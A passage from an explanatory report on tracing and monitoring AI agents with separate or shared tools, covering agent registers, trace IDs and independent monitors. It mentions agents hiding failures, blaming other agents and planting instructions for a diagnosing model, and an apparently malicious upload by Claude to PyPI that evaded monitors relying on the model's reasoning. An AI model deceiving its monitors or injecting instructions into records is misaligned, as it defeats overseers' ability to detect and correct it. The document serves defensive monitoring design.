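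#### A central register of agents

A register could show which organisation operates an agent and whom to contact. Forkast compares the IETF's early discussions of shared infrastructure for finding agents to the early days of DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. A register might have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI sooner, but only if the attacking agent had revealed a registered identity.

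A register entry does not prove that an agent is genuine. In the minutes of W3C's *CCG Atlantic* meeting (2026), Dylan Hobbs of Vouched points out that anyone can copy an MCP server, so users may not know whether they have reached the real one. Vouched, which sells identity products for agents, proposes that agents sign every tool call. In its demonstration, a checkout tool would not run until the user approved the purchase, which created a signed credential naming the agent and its permissions. Such a credential would be much better evidence than a register entry, but a demonstration does not show how well the system works across many companies.

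A register also contains no history of actions. It could confirm that agent-77c0 exists, but not that it deleted a table.

#### Language models that reconcile records afterwards

A language model could compare records that share no ID and suggest which belong together, such as an agent's plan and a database command that both refer to customers_old. This requires no changes to old tools, so it could be useful where the ID is already lost.

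The closest measurements come from Casper, a program that repaired inconsistent traces from Alibaba's services without using a language model. According to Tufts University's DOCC Lab, it raised the share of accurately reconstructed traces from 58% to 84% in 2021 data, and from 86% to nearly 99% in 2022 data. Those records all came from one company's tracing system, so the results probably overstate what any method could achieve with three unrelated monitors and a supplier's log.

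Liu and colleagues' test showed that language models make many mistakes even when they have all the evidence. They also introduce a new risk, because an agent's records may contain text meant to mislead the model. Pei warns that an agent could hide a failure, blame another agent or insert instructions for the model that diagnoses the problem. A model's suggested links should therefore cite the original records so that a person can check the links.

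Dang and colleagues used AI to repair the code that loses the ID and could test each repair by rerunning the work. An investigator usually can't check a guess about an old record this way, especially if the agent deleted something. Repairing the code also helps with every later request.

### The case for separate tools

Separate tools can fail independently. If a leak monitor and a deletion monitor do, and each is down 1% of the time, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. On a single platform, one outage or one stolen administrator's password could disable both. Using different monitoring methods also helps when an agent misleads a monitor. The monitors that missed Claude's malicious upload to PyPI had relied on the model's reasoning, which a monitor that looked only at the upload would not have used.

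Specialised tools also keep details that others ignore. A data-leakage tool can recognise a customer's account number, while a database records which table an agent deleted. One kind of monitor can notice activity that another misses. Iqbal, who works for the network security company Zscaler, analysed 28 minutes of one company's traffic. File-based data-leakage controls raised no alerts when a coding tool uploaded 56 KB of what was probably source code, but all 57 of the tool's connections could be identified from its network traffic. However, the sample covers only one coding tool, Zscaler sells network monitoring, and recognising a program is easier than recognising a leak.

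Many urgent decisions need only one tool. A data-leakage tool can block a file of card numbers without identifying the agent that sent it, and an administrator can restore a table before anyone finds out who requested the deletion. Waiting for a complete account of what happened could make the damage worse.

A company with separate tools can replace one without losing the others, and can add a specialist product for an agent that its main vendor doesn't support. It avoids relying on a vendor to monitor that vendor's own agents. It also doesn't have to put every prompt, file and customer record in one place, where a single break-in would expose them all.

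These are strong reasons to keep detectors and stores of evidence separate, but much weaker reasons to keep separate identifiers, because a leak monitor is no more reliable for using a different session ID from the database's.

### Separate tools with a shared identifier

Trace Context was designed for companies that use several vendors' tools. In W3C's example, a request passes between services monitored by two tracing systems, Congo and Rojo. Both use the same trace ID, and each adds its own data to a second header, "tracestate", without changing the other's entry. Neither vendor has to adopt the other's database or detection rules.

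Kühlewind and Birkholz go further and rely on separate recorders. They do not trust the agent's account of its own behaviour, so they want services to keep independent records to check it against. If one platform wrote all the records, those records would match even when the platform was wrong.

A shared ID creates a new weakness common to all the tools. If a bug in the coding agent's harness gave two employees' sessions the same ID, every tool would merge them, and the tools' agreement would look like confirmation that the sessions were one. Each tool should therefore also keep the device, account and time it observed. If a record has m.osei's trace ID but comes from another employee's laptop, an analyst should investigate before accepting the link.

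A company can use staged sessions to test this arrangement as well as to measure matching errors. It could switch off each tool in turn and check that the others still raise alerts and that the remaining records still join. It could then remove the ID from some requests and copy a false one into others. Good tools would still detect leaks and deletions without the ID, and the analysts' system would flag false IDs instead of merging the sessions.
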